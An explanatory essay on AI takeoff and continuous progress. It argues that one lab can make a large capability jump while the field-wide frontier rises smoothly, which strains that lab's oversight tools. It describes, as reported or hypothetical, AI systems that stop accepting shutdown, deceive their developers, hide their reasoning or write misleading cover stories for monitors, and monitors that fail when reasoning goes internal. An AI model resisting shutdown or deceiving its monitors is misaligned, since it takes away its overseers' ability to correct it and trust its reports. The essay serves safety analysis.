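# Smooth AI progress across the field and sudden jumps inside one lab

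## What are a sharp left turn and continuous progress?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers want. Researchers test their alignment methods on the systems they have and hope the same methods will work on stronger ones. A sharp left turn is a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalize, meaning they carry over to many domains outside its training, but the alignment that held before does not. The developers then have a far more powerful system than the last one, and their old methods no longer control it.

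Many people in the field doubt that a sharp left turn would come without warning, because they expect AI to keep improving in fairly small steps, which they call continuous progress. If every system is only a little stronger than the one before, failures should appear early, in systems too weak to do much harm. But "the one before" could mean the best previous system in the world or the same developer's best previous system, and the first can be much stronger than the second.

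### The sharp left turn

The term "sharp left turn" comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some team would eventually train an AI that works well far outside its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough that it could threaten the whole world more or less on its own. It would probably not need specific training for its most impressive feats. Soares points out that humans reached the Moon without first being selected by evolution for rocket engineering.

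Human evolution is also his main analogy for the failure of alignment. Natural selection "trained" apes for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an animal and its relatives in passing on their genes. Apes could not reason about genes, so they served that goal through hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about genes, they kept the desires and ignored the goal, for example by inventing contraception.

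Soares then imagines a developer, OpenMind, that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to follow objectives that the staff describe in English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game, which stands in for accepting shutdown, and it refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft, which stands in for keeping its side effects small. It also answers moral dilemmas correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, what the AI learned about thinking accurately still works, but it is no longer willing to be shut down, and it starts to deceive the staff where deception helps.

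Soares argues that a system's reasoning skills would survive while the reflexes its developers trained in would not, because good thinking is an attractor. Many different tasks reward the same habits of accurate reasoning, so training pushes the system towards them. No equally strong force pushes its goals towards what the developers want. A capable system with almost any goal also has a reason to keep running, since it can achieve little once it is switched off, and that reason works against the trained reflexes.

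A sharp left turn does not require an AI that rewrites its own code. Soares allows that self-improvement could cause one, but humans outstripped the other animals without that ability. He says good behaviour in weaker systems will not reassure him, because he expects AIs to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security. He admits that this makes his view hard to test early. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps so could AIs that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn.

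The argument relies heavily on a single historical case, human evolution. One commenter on Soares's post argued that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between evolution and AI development, so the analogy alone cannot show which solutions fail. Others hold the reverse of Soares's thesis, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, sets out their case and traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI, but still reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

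### Why small steps look like protection

Suppose a training method has a flaw that makes models deceive their developers. If models improve in small steps, the first model with the flaw will probably deceive clumsily. Its developers catch the deception, change the method and try it on the next model, which is only slightly better at deceiving. With luck, the repairs always stay ahead of the problem. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* summarizes this scenario as one in which people get to see and experiment with precursor AIs before any AI can cause a catastrophe.

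Large developers have built their safety strategies on this reasoning. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect human-level AI to arrive at a single moment, when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. To practise for that moment, it treated weak systems with caution out of proportion to their abilities, which is why it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so it follows a policy of iterative deployment, in which it releases each system, watches what happens in real use, and applies the lessons to making the next one safe.

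Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give a more exact version in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. One assumption behind their whole plan is "approximate continuity", which means that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, with the computing power, data and research effort put into AI development. They write that a developer who went in one step from a chatbot to an AI that made all human work obsolete would very likely meet some major problem that nobody had foreseen.

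The assumption lets Shah and colleagues test their safety methods as they go and discover which of their beliefs were wrong. They can prepare for the capabilities that could plausibly appear over the next few scales of training and leave more distant ones for later. They can also build defences early, for instance by hardening the closed environments in which models run before any model can copy itself out. They expect people to need AI help in supervising AI, so the gap in capability between supervisor and supervised matters a great deal. They think an overseer can manage a system with moderately stronger capabilities, though perhaps not a superintelligence, and that the task gets harder as the gap grows.

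They accept some sudden improvements, provided a model does not go from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably. The disasters they worry about involve complex plans, which an unreliable model would botch. Sudden improvements should also be rare enough for developers to handle each one with reasonable effort. Finally, each should be limited to a narrow skill, because a model that suddenly improves at one skill will usually still lack others it needs for real work.

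Continuous progress can still be fast, because Shah and colleagues measure smoothness against inputs and assume nothing about calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, the research effort behind each new model could multiply within a short time, and capabilities could rise just as quickly without breaking the assumption. Shah and colleagues plan to have AI do much of the safety work too, so that preparation speeds up along with the danger. This requires safety research to speed up about as much as capabilities research, which they expect in the near term but find hard to predict after that.

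Critics have questioned this point. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives only its author's views, notes that forecasters usually call progress continuous when it matches the trend one would have extrapolated from past data. A predictable trend can still have terrible results. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* adds that when danger grows gradually, researchers may take each small step without reassessing the risk. Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky go further on the website for their book, where *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* denies that the speed of AI's ascent affects the outcome at all.

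### Slightly stronger than what?

Even if small steps do offer protection, despite those doubts, the argument depends on the starting point we choose for a step.

A gym shows how progress can be smooth across a field but sudden inside one lab. The gym's strongest member presses 100 kg, and its spotters, who catch the bar if it falls, have never handled more. The regional record is 182 kg and rises by about two kilos a year. Then a new member joins who presses 180 kg. People who follow the record notice nothing, because it hasn't been broken, but the gym's spotters now have to be ready to catch almost twice the weight they are used to.

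The record corresponds to the **frontier**, the capability of the strongest AI system anyone has at a given time, released or not. **World-level continuity** means that the frontier rises in small steps, with no large break from its earlier trend. The newcomer's arrival corresponds to a **lab-level jump**, a large gap between one developer's new model and its previous best. ("Lab" is the field's usual word for a company that trains such models.) The gym's **lag** is its distance behind the record before the newcomer came, which was 82 kg, or about forty years at two kilos a year. An AI developer's lag is most naturally measured in points on a capability scale or in months.

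The people beside the bench correspond to an AI developer's **checking tools**. These include evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves; monitors, which track its actions for signs of trouble; interpretability methods, which examine its internal computations; and earlier models that oversee the new one. The **oversight gap** is the difference in capability between a model and whatever is checking it. A gym could ask stronger people from elsewhere to help, and an AI developer can similarly bring in an **outside evaluator**, an organization that tests its models but isn't part of the company. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a barbell's weight is printed on its plates, while a developer learns how strong a new model is largely through the same tools whose adequacy is in doubt.

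Some of the expected benefits of continuous progress require only that the frontier advance smoothly across the field. If one developer releases a model that can find flaws in software, the others have reason to expect the same skill in their own models before long. Shah and colleagues value iterative deployment partly because a model's users are collectively likely to discover capabilities that the company missed. These discoveries also help competitors, at least when the stronger model is public.

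The cycle of catching and repairing faults also requires a developer to run its own tools on its own models, see where the tools fail and improve them before the next model arrives. A rival may have worked carefully through every intermediate stage, but the developer doesn't get the rival's monitors, training data or staff experience unless the rival shares them. So a lab that jumps from far behind to the frontier may know from watching others roughly what its new model can do, but have no tools that have ever worked on a model that strong.

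Soares reports an objection that depends on the same distinction. People tell him that before a small team builds an AI able to kill everyone, some larger actor such as a state will have a slightly worse one that is good enough to stop any single system from taking control of the future. This argument assumes continuous progress across the world and relies on somebody else's AI for protection. He replies that humans put a sharp kink in the curves of the whole animal kingdom, since with their machines they far exceed other animals in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. He is denying that the frontier will rise smoothly, which leaves open what would happen if it did and one lab still made a sudden jump.

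### Christiano's test measures the world

The best-known definition of gradual progress is also about the world, and comes from a debate over "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. It remained unclear what would count as completing a takeoff.

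In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a testable definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. When *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reviewed the debate, world output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing just under 3% a year. Christiano therefore claims that growth will average about 19% a year over four years before it reaches 100% in one year.

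Even his slow takeoff would feel quick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case where AI can substitute perfectly for human labour and AI output triples every year. Call human output 1. In the year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, total output goes from 2 to 4, which is the first doubling within a year. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, so the total was about 1.01. Over those four years the total rose to 2, which is slightly less than a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output pushes it past one. This case therefore meets his test for a slow takeoff, even though AI output went from about 1% of human output to 100% in four years.

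Christiano expects this order of events because he thinks we will probably have a slightly worse AI before we have an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse AI would already transform the economy. He and Yudkowsky argued over that step at length in September 2021. By "we," Christiano means humanity, so the same developer need not own both systems. His post allows a slow takeoff to happen across the broader economy or inside one large firm.

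World output is the total value of the final goods and services that all countries produce in a year, and a new model that no customer can use yet barely affects it. Suppose the economy is halfway through its four-year doubling when a trailing lab finishes training a model as strong as the leader's. The takeoff is still slow by Christiano's test and the frontier has not moved, but the lab's staff now have to judge the new model with tools they built for a much weaker one.

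## How can one lab jump while the field moves smoothly?

A trailing lab can make a large jump without moving the frontier, because most of the jump repeats progress that another lab has already made. A little algebra makes this exact and shows why the same isn't true of the leading lab.

### The jump and the lag

Let F stand for the frontier, in points on some capability scale, and let M stand for the score of one lab's best model. The lab's lag, L, is the distance between them:

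L = F − M

The frontier includes the lab's own models, so the lag can't be negative, and it is zero for the leading lab. Rearranging the formula gives M = F − L.

Now compare two moments, such as the day before the lab finishes a new model (moment 1) and the day after (moment 2). The lab's jump, J, is the rise in its best score between them:

J = M₂ − M₁

J = (F₂ − L₂) − (F₁ − L₁)

J = (F₂ − F₁) + (L₁ − L₂)

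A lab's jump equals the rise in the frontier plus the fall in the lab's lag behind it. In the gym example, the record didn't move and the best lift went from 82 kg below it to 2 kg below it, a rise of 80 kg.

When the field progresses smoothly, the frontier rises only a little at a time, but that doesn't limit how far behind a lab can be. When a lab overtakes the leader, its jump equals its old lag plus the small amount by which it raises the frontier.

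A lab that already leads has no lag to make up, so its jump can't exceed the rise in the frontier. If the frontier moves in small steps, the leading lab does too. This holds only if the scale measures the capabilities that matter and the frontier includes unreleased models.

### An example with numbers

The following numbers are illustrative, but the pace is realistic. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standardized tests) into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its list of record-setting models, the record rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 162.5 in June 2026, or roughly 15 points a year.

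Suppose the frontier rises at a steady 15 points a year and a lab is six months behind, or 7.5 points. The lab then finishes a model that beats the leader's by 1 point. It has jumped 8.5 points, 7.5 to catch up and 1 to pass the leader, while the frontier has risen by only 1. A leader that checks its models every three months sees steps of 3.75 points.

| Lab | Lag before | Rise in frontier | Lag after | Jump |
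|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing lab passes the leader by 1 point | 7.5 | 1 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Trailing lab draws level | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Trailing lab halves its lag | 7.5 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Leader, over three months | 0 | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 |

The lag here is measured just before the lab releases its new model. If the lab was six months behind when it finished its previous model, and the leader kept advancing during the three months the lab spent on the next one, the lag has grown to nine months, or 11.25 points. The lab then needs a jump of 12.25 points to pass the leader by 1 point.

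Converting points into time can help show how large a jump is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* measures breaks in the trends of older technologies by how many years of progress at the previous rate each one equals. At 15 points a year, the frontier's 1-point rise equals about 24 days of progress, and the trailing lab's 8.5-point rise equals almost seven months.

The same arithmetic applies when several labs take turns in the lead. If five equally good labs each finish a new model every six months, at evenly spaced times, the frontier still rises by 15 points a year, or 1.5 points with each new model. But each lab improves by 7.5 points at a time, because the other four have raised the record by 6 points since its last turn. If only one of these labs existed and it kept the same pace, the frontier would rise in steps of 7.5 points, so adding labs makes the frontier smoother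 without making each lab's own steps smaller.

Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, may be a real example of a model that looks like a jump within one lab but not across the field. Benjamin Todd reports that the model looks on trend on an index covering the whole field, but looks like about six months of progress in little more than two on Anthropic's own version of the index. A commenter replied that both charts use the same underlying scores, and that the field-wide chart only converts them so that readers can compare Anthropic's models with those of OpenAI and Google. If the commenter is right, the charts give different impressions mainly because they compare Mythos with different earlier models.

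The limit on a leader's jump is also less reliable in practice than in algebra. The scale can miss the skill that matters, the strongest models can be secret, the checks can be too far apart, and a new design can make the old tools useless.

### An average can hide a jump in one skill

Christiano's test uses world output, which adds up so many things that a sudden gain in one model's hacking skill would barely change it. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that economic growth is overrated as a measure of takeoff and that AI could take over before growth speeds up.

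Indices of AI capability are closer to what safety researchers care about, but they too combine many things. Suppose an index averages ten skills equally, and in three months nine of them rise by 1 point while the tenth, say designing cyberattacks, rises by 20. The average rises by 2.9 points, less than the 3.75 that the trend predicts. Anyone watching only the average would conclude that progress had slowed slightly.

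The ECI is more sophisticated than an average. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits these numbers across many models and benchmarks at once, so each model gets one value of C across all benchmarks. Epoch says it designed the index to reflect broad ability "rather than performance on specific skills".

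Epoch measures a single skill by keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes fixed and fitting C again using only benchmarks from that field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, so it is better at mathematics than its general score would suggest. These separate scores can reveal a one-off jump, but they can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than other skills over the years, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

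The general ECI would be poor at detecting a jump in cybersecurity capabilities because it includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI had to add some to build a separate cyber index. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on that index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

Even with a separate index, the tests must be hard enough to distinguish the models. Many of the tests that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, meaning that scores were close to the maximum. At this flat top of the S-curve, two models of quite different ability get almost the same score. The gap became visible on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

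Cybersecurity involves several skills. Epoch found that Mythos Preview was clearly a jump in writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a known weakness, but couldn't tell how much better it was at finding weaknesses. Companies using it reported far more weaknesses, but they were also spending far more on the search. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the spending would require giving old and new models the same budget.

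A jump also has to stand out from a trend, and the trend may be based on only a few models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. Its estimate of the doubling time before Mythos falls between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. The institute takes this as a sign that no single model drives the trend, but lists the small number of models as a source of uncertainty.

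Another approach is to replace the single score for general ability with four, one of them for fluid intelligence, as *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does. Four of the model's ten runs settled on a second solution, which made a difference of months or years to some forecasts of when AI will pass human experts.

A more basic worry is that equal gains in points may not be equal gains in capability. Epoch intends the ECI to be linear, so that in theory going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* disputes that any scale can achieve this. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the distance between scores depends on modelling assumptions, and warns that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large jump in capability. If so, two gains of the same number of points could add very different amounts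 to what a lab has to control.

OpenAI's data offer an example. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better, and OpenAI reports the logarithm. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerging below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76 and began to get answers to long-standing questions, one after another. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says it wasn't obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will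 be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

Perplexity and the ECI also show jumps at different times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that OpenAI's perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved hugely by GPT-6.2. But the ECI record rose by more than 7 points in the second half of 2025 alone, near the end of the flat stretch. One reason is that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from having models reason step by step before they answer, a limitation that Mint's *What is perplexity metric* mentions in its summary of Pachocki's essay. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is also partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

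Detecting a jump in one skill requires a separate scale for each dangerous skill, tests that the best models still partly fail, and equal budgets for old and new models. Detecting skills that nobody has thought of requires more open-ended tests, like OpenAI's practice of giving each new model unsolved problems.

### The strongest models may be secret

Outsiders mostly see the models that labs have released. Suppose the apparent leader stands at 160 while a rival has a secret model at 165. The apparent leader is really 5 points behind, so it can jump 5 points without raising the true frontier, even though outsiders thought its lead safely limited its jumps.

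Secrecy can also make a jump look bigger than it was. If a lab releases two models 9 points apart, the public sees one large jump, but the lab may have trained two models in between, in steps of 3 points, and improved its monitors on each of them. We can learn little about a lab-level jump by comparing releases unless we know what the lab had in-house.

Several labs hold stronger models back. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", a model the company had released in June. By November, the reported gap was wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed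 sources who say both companies have models "far more powerful" than their public ones.

Nobody can convert "somewhat" and "far" into points. Calculating a lab's true lag would require scores for every leading lab's best internal model on a shared scale, and the date each model was finished. OpenAI's perplexity figures are a start, and Pachocki admits that publishing them gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position. But labs use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their perplexities aren't yet comparable.

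### The checks may be too far apart

If a leader's models improve by 15 points a year, they gain 3.75 points between checks three months apart and 7.5 points between checks six months apart. So a leader that checks only twice a year sees a jump almost as large as the 8.5-point jump of the lab that was six months behind.

Anthropic's published risk reports also come three to six months apart, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic also tests its models between reports, so the public gets full assessments less often than the company runs tests.

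A fixed schedule works less well when progress accelerates. If the pace doubled to 30 points a year, quarterly checks would find steps of 7.5 points. A lab could instead set the time between checks by dividing the largest step it is willing to take by the current pace. To keep steps below 2 points, it would have to check about every seven weeks at 15 points a year and every three and a half weeks at 30. The Free Press Journal reports that improvement on OpenAI's perplexity measure sped up steeply in 2026, so acceleration is a practical concern.

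A single model's abilities can also change a lot during training. Epoch distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, from the much better version that Anthropic gave to partners in April. Anyone who tested only the early version would have badly underestimated the later one.

Many tests happen just before release, which may be too late. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 post by the evaluation non-profit METR, argues that such tests do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. OpenAI has since moved towards earlier checks. Safety measures it published in November 2026 include assessing risk at several stages of development, the Hong Kong site unwire.hk (2026) reports.

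To measure its steps, a lab would have to score its models at regular points during training and find the largest gain from one full safety check to the next. It should also record what each model was allowed to do between those checks. A five-point gain is more worrying in a model that is already writing the company's code than in one with no internet access.

### A new design can defeat old tools

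The algebra tracks only capability, so it misses cases in which the lab's tools stop working for some other reason. Suppose the lab has a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The lab replaces it with one that solves the same mathematical problems equally well but does most of the reasoning in its internal computations. The score doesn't change, but a monitor that reads the written reasoning loses most of its input.

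Something similar may already be happening. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These models are also more capable than their predecessors, so we can't tell from these reports how much of this behavior comes from their design and how much from their capability.

A smooth performance record doesn't rule out a change of design. Engineers may develop a new method while it is still worse than the old one, and adopt it once it is slightly better. Scores then rise only slightly, even though the system is new. Soares made a related point in 2018 about the game-playing program AlphaZero. He described it as a rebuilt system, not just its predecessor AlphaGo with more training. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* records the remark and a reply from Katja Grace of AI Impacts,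 who said that a discontinuity in training one system matters only if it makes the new system discontinuously better than the previous one. That is a reasonable test for a jump in capability, but it would miss a new design that performs no better and is much harder to monitor.

To find this problem, a lab has to test the tools themselves. It could deliberately train the same fault, such as a habit of sabotaging certain code, into an old and a new model of equal capability. If its monitors catch the fault nine times out of ten in the old model but only four times out of ten in the new one, the lab has lost much of its oversight, even though capability scores haven't changed.

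## What did Christiano, Yudkowsky and others say about this from 2018 to 2021?

Christiano and Yudkowsky both accepted that a single AI project can improve abruptly. They disagreed about whether such a jump could put one project far ahead of everyone else, which would make takeoff abrupt for the whole world. Neither asked whether the project could still check its own model after the jump.

### New systems on steeper curves

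Soares's 2018 remark about AlphaZero was part of a wider argument that smooth progress in existing systems is a poor guide to the next system, which may improve much faster. Grace's condition was that the new system must also end up far better than the previous one.

Both of them could be right. To use made-up numbers, suppose the best system scores 150 points and gains 15 a year, while a new design gains 30 a year. If somebody first builds the new design when it can score 148, it catches up after about seven weeks, and the frontier then rises twice as fast as before without jumping. If nobody builds it until it can score 170, the frontier jumps by 20 points. The new design improves equally fast in both cases, but only the second meets Grace's condition.

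The answer also depends on whose previous system the new one is compared with. If the lab that built the 148-point system had never scored above 120 before, the system meets Grace's condition relative to the lab's own previous best, but not relative to the world's.

### Jumps for projects but not for the state of the art

Christiano distinguished individual projects from the field most directly in September 2021. He and Yudkowsky were discussing whether a strange, powerful prototype could go straight from doing nothing to having a large effect, and Christiano wanted a precedent. Yudkowsky suggested an AI system that starts working only when somebody tells its builders about a particular technique, such as batch normalization, which makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano said this would happen "all the time for individual AI projects but not for sota" (state of the art, the best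 result anyone has achieved). He explained that the leading projects have already made the easy improvements, so giant ones are hard for them to find.

In terms of the formula above, Christiano expected a project's lag to sometimes shrink suddenly while the frontier rose slowly. For example, a team might be behind partly because it has never heard of batch normalization, which it could learn about in one conversation. The leading team can't catch up this way because it has nobody ahead of it to learn from.

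He allowed for one other kind of giant win, in which a new competitor improves faster than the established ones. The size of the jump then depends on whether people first build the new thing when it is already a big leap forward or when it is still "slightly worse than the predecessor". Christiano bet on the second. This is the 148-point case. He accepted that steeper curves exist and expected them to cross the old curve from below.

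Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the gap between released and internal models when they argued about Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had recently shown. Yudkowsky thought Codex started from a surprisingly high level compared with the previous coding assistant on the market, and specified that he was not comparing it with OpenAI's earlier prototypes. Christiano thought Codex was still nearly useless. He expected such models to become more useful fairly smoothly, with the size of each visible step depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release models.

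Christiano was confident about the frontier mostly because of how much money the industry would invest. He estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, plus about $100 billion on hardware research. He expected the total to be in the trillions by the time AI was close to transforming the economy. He thought a company couldn't easily pull ahead of an industry that had invested that much, though he conceded that it could happen. He also thought that large coalitions, which can raise huge sums and hire many people, would systematically beat small ones.

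The researcher Carl Shulman made a statistical version of this argument in a follow-up conversation among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. When thousands or millions of people contribute to a technology, their many small advances add up to fairly steady progress, even if individual advances vary in size. Shulman expected progress to accelerate wildly once AI began to improve AI. But he thought it unlikely that somebody would also stumble on an unprecedented algorithm at exactly that time, which he called a "separate, additional miracle".

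Shulman's averaging smooths the total but not each contributor's own progress, as with the five labs that took turns in the lead.

### Prototypes, secrets and leads

Yudkowsky replied that the decisive system may not come from the crowded part of the field. He noted that many technologies began as unprecedented prototypes within large fields. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of what the world spent on travelling machines, and the first atomic pile was a tiny part of military research. Similarly, the world was investing billions in better software when AlphaGo was built, but as far as he knew, no other medium-sized team with a large company's chips behind it was trying to build a system just like it.

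Yudkowsky connected this with the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, something people could know but few yet do. He read Christiano's forecast as requiring a world without secrets about how to build a human-level AI. Everybody would have to know which research path leads there, and everybody who could profit from it would have to be investing already. Otherwise somebody could spend $1 billion on computing power for the right path before anybody else had spent $100 million on it. He pointed out that competitors hadn't closed every gap even in semiconductors, where they invest billions. The chip manufacturer TSMC had an advantage its competitors lacked, as Intel had before it, and he thought DeepMind had one in AI.

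Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, returned to the question a week later. Christiano answered that investment in "better software" was irrelevant to Go, where progress could be so fast because hardly anybody had invested in Go programs. He argued that AlphaGo would be a good model of dangerous AI only if people also neglected the problem of gaining a decisive advantage over everybody else, and he didn't believe they would.

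Christiano thought nuclear weapons were the most extreme precedent, but that even they fitted his view fairly well. The United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project took a couple of per cent of the US munitions budget. He thought it would have taken more years and tens of billions of dollars to make the bomb a large improvement in destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane would support his own argument just as well as the bomb. Christiano replied that the aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered, and that it became an industry along the way.

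Cotra explained this last disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of measure. In the follow-up, Christiano and colleagues discussed the example of the first flight. It suddenly raised the height that a machine could fly, which very few people were trying to increase, but made no immediate difference to the cost of travelling a mile, which a whole industry was trying to reduce. Christiano expected smooth progress in the second kind of measure.

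Christiano's reasons for expecting a smooth frontier are strongest for commercially valuable skills and weaker for skills that a model picks up as a by-product. Those by-product skills may be the ones that matter to a safety team, because a capability can be dangerous even if nobody is selling it, and a skill that no customer pays for may not have a benchmark either.

In a conversation with Christiano in November, Yudkowsky gave another reason why investors might fund the wrong kinds of AI. He imagined somebody who invests in making cheetahs faster and can copy any other species. This investor would envy falcons and ignore humans, who couldn't outrun a cheetah until they could build vehicles. By then, humans had almost finished taking over the world. Human-level AI might similarly be a poor product until very late, leading investors to put their money into other kinds of AI.

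Christiano accepted the story about cheetahs but denied that it settled the matter. He argued that what counts is when AI becomes useful for research, including AI research. He expected even a mediocre version of the eventual system to be extremely valuable for research years before any system could take over. Many investors would then have reason to fund the right approach early.

Yudkowsky had some historical evidence for his view. He said he couldn't reconcile Christiano's view, as he understood it, with the software industry between 1980 and 2000, when small companies repeatedly built better products than large ones. He also said that humans had won the evolutionary race with no competitors. Christiano replied that humans did have competitors, who were tens of millions of years behind, and admitted that this outcome looked more like Yudkowsky's forecast than his own. But he didn't find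 the example persuasive, because animals can't pool their resources as investors do.

Cotra asked whether the real disagreement was about which trend to follow. Christiano was extrapolating from progress and spending across a whole industry. She suggested Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong trend because an upset could come from an area with only a few people in it. Yudkowsky gave a broader answer. He thought this kind of extrapolation had worked well for solar power and computer chips but would have failed completely before humans appeared, because humans were unlike what came before.

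### How far ahead was AlphaGo?

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about computer Go, where progress could be measured. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional player in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo broke the trend and should have embarrassed people who expected smooth progress. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump, and went through the numbers at a meeting with colleagues on 21 September.

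He first measured progress in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker Go player gets at the start to even out the game. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The version of AlphaGo that first beat a professional was four or five stones better than the best program of four years earlier, and about one of those stones came from using more computing power during the game. By this measure, AlphaGo was close to the trend.

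Christiano called AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, though he and Yudkowsky also referred to it as AlphaGo Zero. It was about eight stones stronger than AlphaGo, which put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra computing power, Christiano called it about six years ahead of schedule, and said he would still grant that it was five years ahead of its nearest competitor.

Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in Go by handicap stones. He asked what the history of chess programs would look like if somebody measured it in pawn handicaps. He thought the obvious measure was Elo, a rating system based on how often one player beats another. He worried that if somebody had later restated the history in stones, they had fiddled with the measure until AlphaGo looked predictable. Going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. He also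 doubted that the earlier programs had been as good as strong amateurs, except perhaps under special conditions such as timed matches.

Christiano answered that he was already using "stone" as a name for a fixed difference in Elo, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky let the point go. But Christiano then did the calculation again in Elo points and found that he had understated the jump. DeepMind's figures put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, and he estimated that earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year:

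3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

The 5 is the number of years that had actually passed. He attributed at least two of the eleven years to better hardware during play, and he thought that ratings from games a program plays against versions of itself exaggerate differences at the top. He therefore lowered his estimate to between seven and nine years. In a later note, his best guess was "probably 10 years ahead", which he agreed was a lot more than five.

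A 200-point lead means that the stronger player should score about 76% in a long match. With a 3,200-point lead, the weaker player should score about one point in every hundred million games. Nobody can measure such a gap by playing the two programs against each other, so it has to be estimated from games between programs of intermediate strength, and errors can build up. Christiano's discount was reasonable, but a jump remains under any plausible discount.

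Part of the argument was about how much a trend line proves when someone finds it after the event. Yudkowsky recalled that AI researchers had not announced, a year before AlphaGo, that they were about to beat professional Go players. Expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, and he admitted that he hadn't disagreed with them at the time. He complained that people can always look back and find a trend line that fits what happened. Christiano's 2014 graph is a partial answer, since nobody chose it to make AlphaGo look normal, but AlphaZero arrived about a decade earlier than that graph implied.

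Christiano attributed the decade to a change in who was doing the research. He had already told Yudkowsky that an advance like AlphaGo happens when the state of the art passes from an individual programmer to a large lab. In that earlier conversation, they discussed plotting Go strength against research spending instead of time. Christiano expected the curve to look unremarkable after adjusting for the difference between one programmer and a large team at DeepMind. This resembles the "approximate continuity" that Shah and colleagues later assumed.

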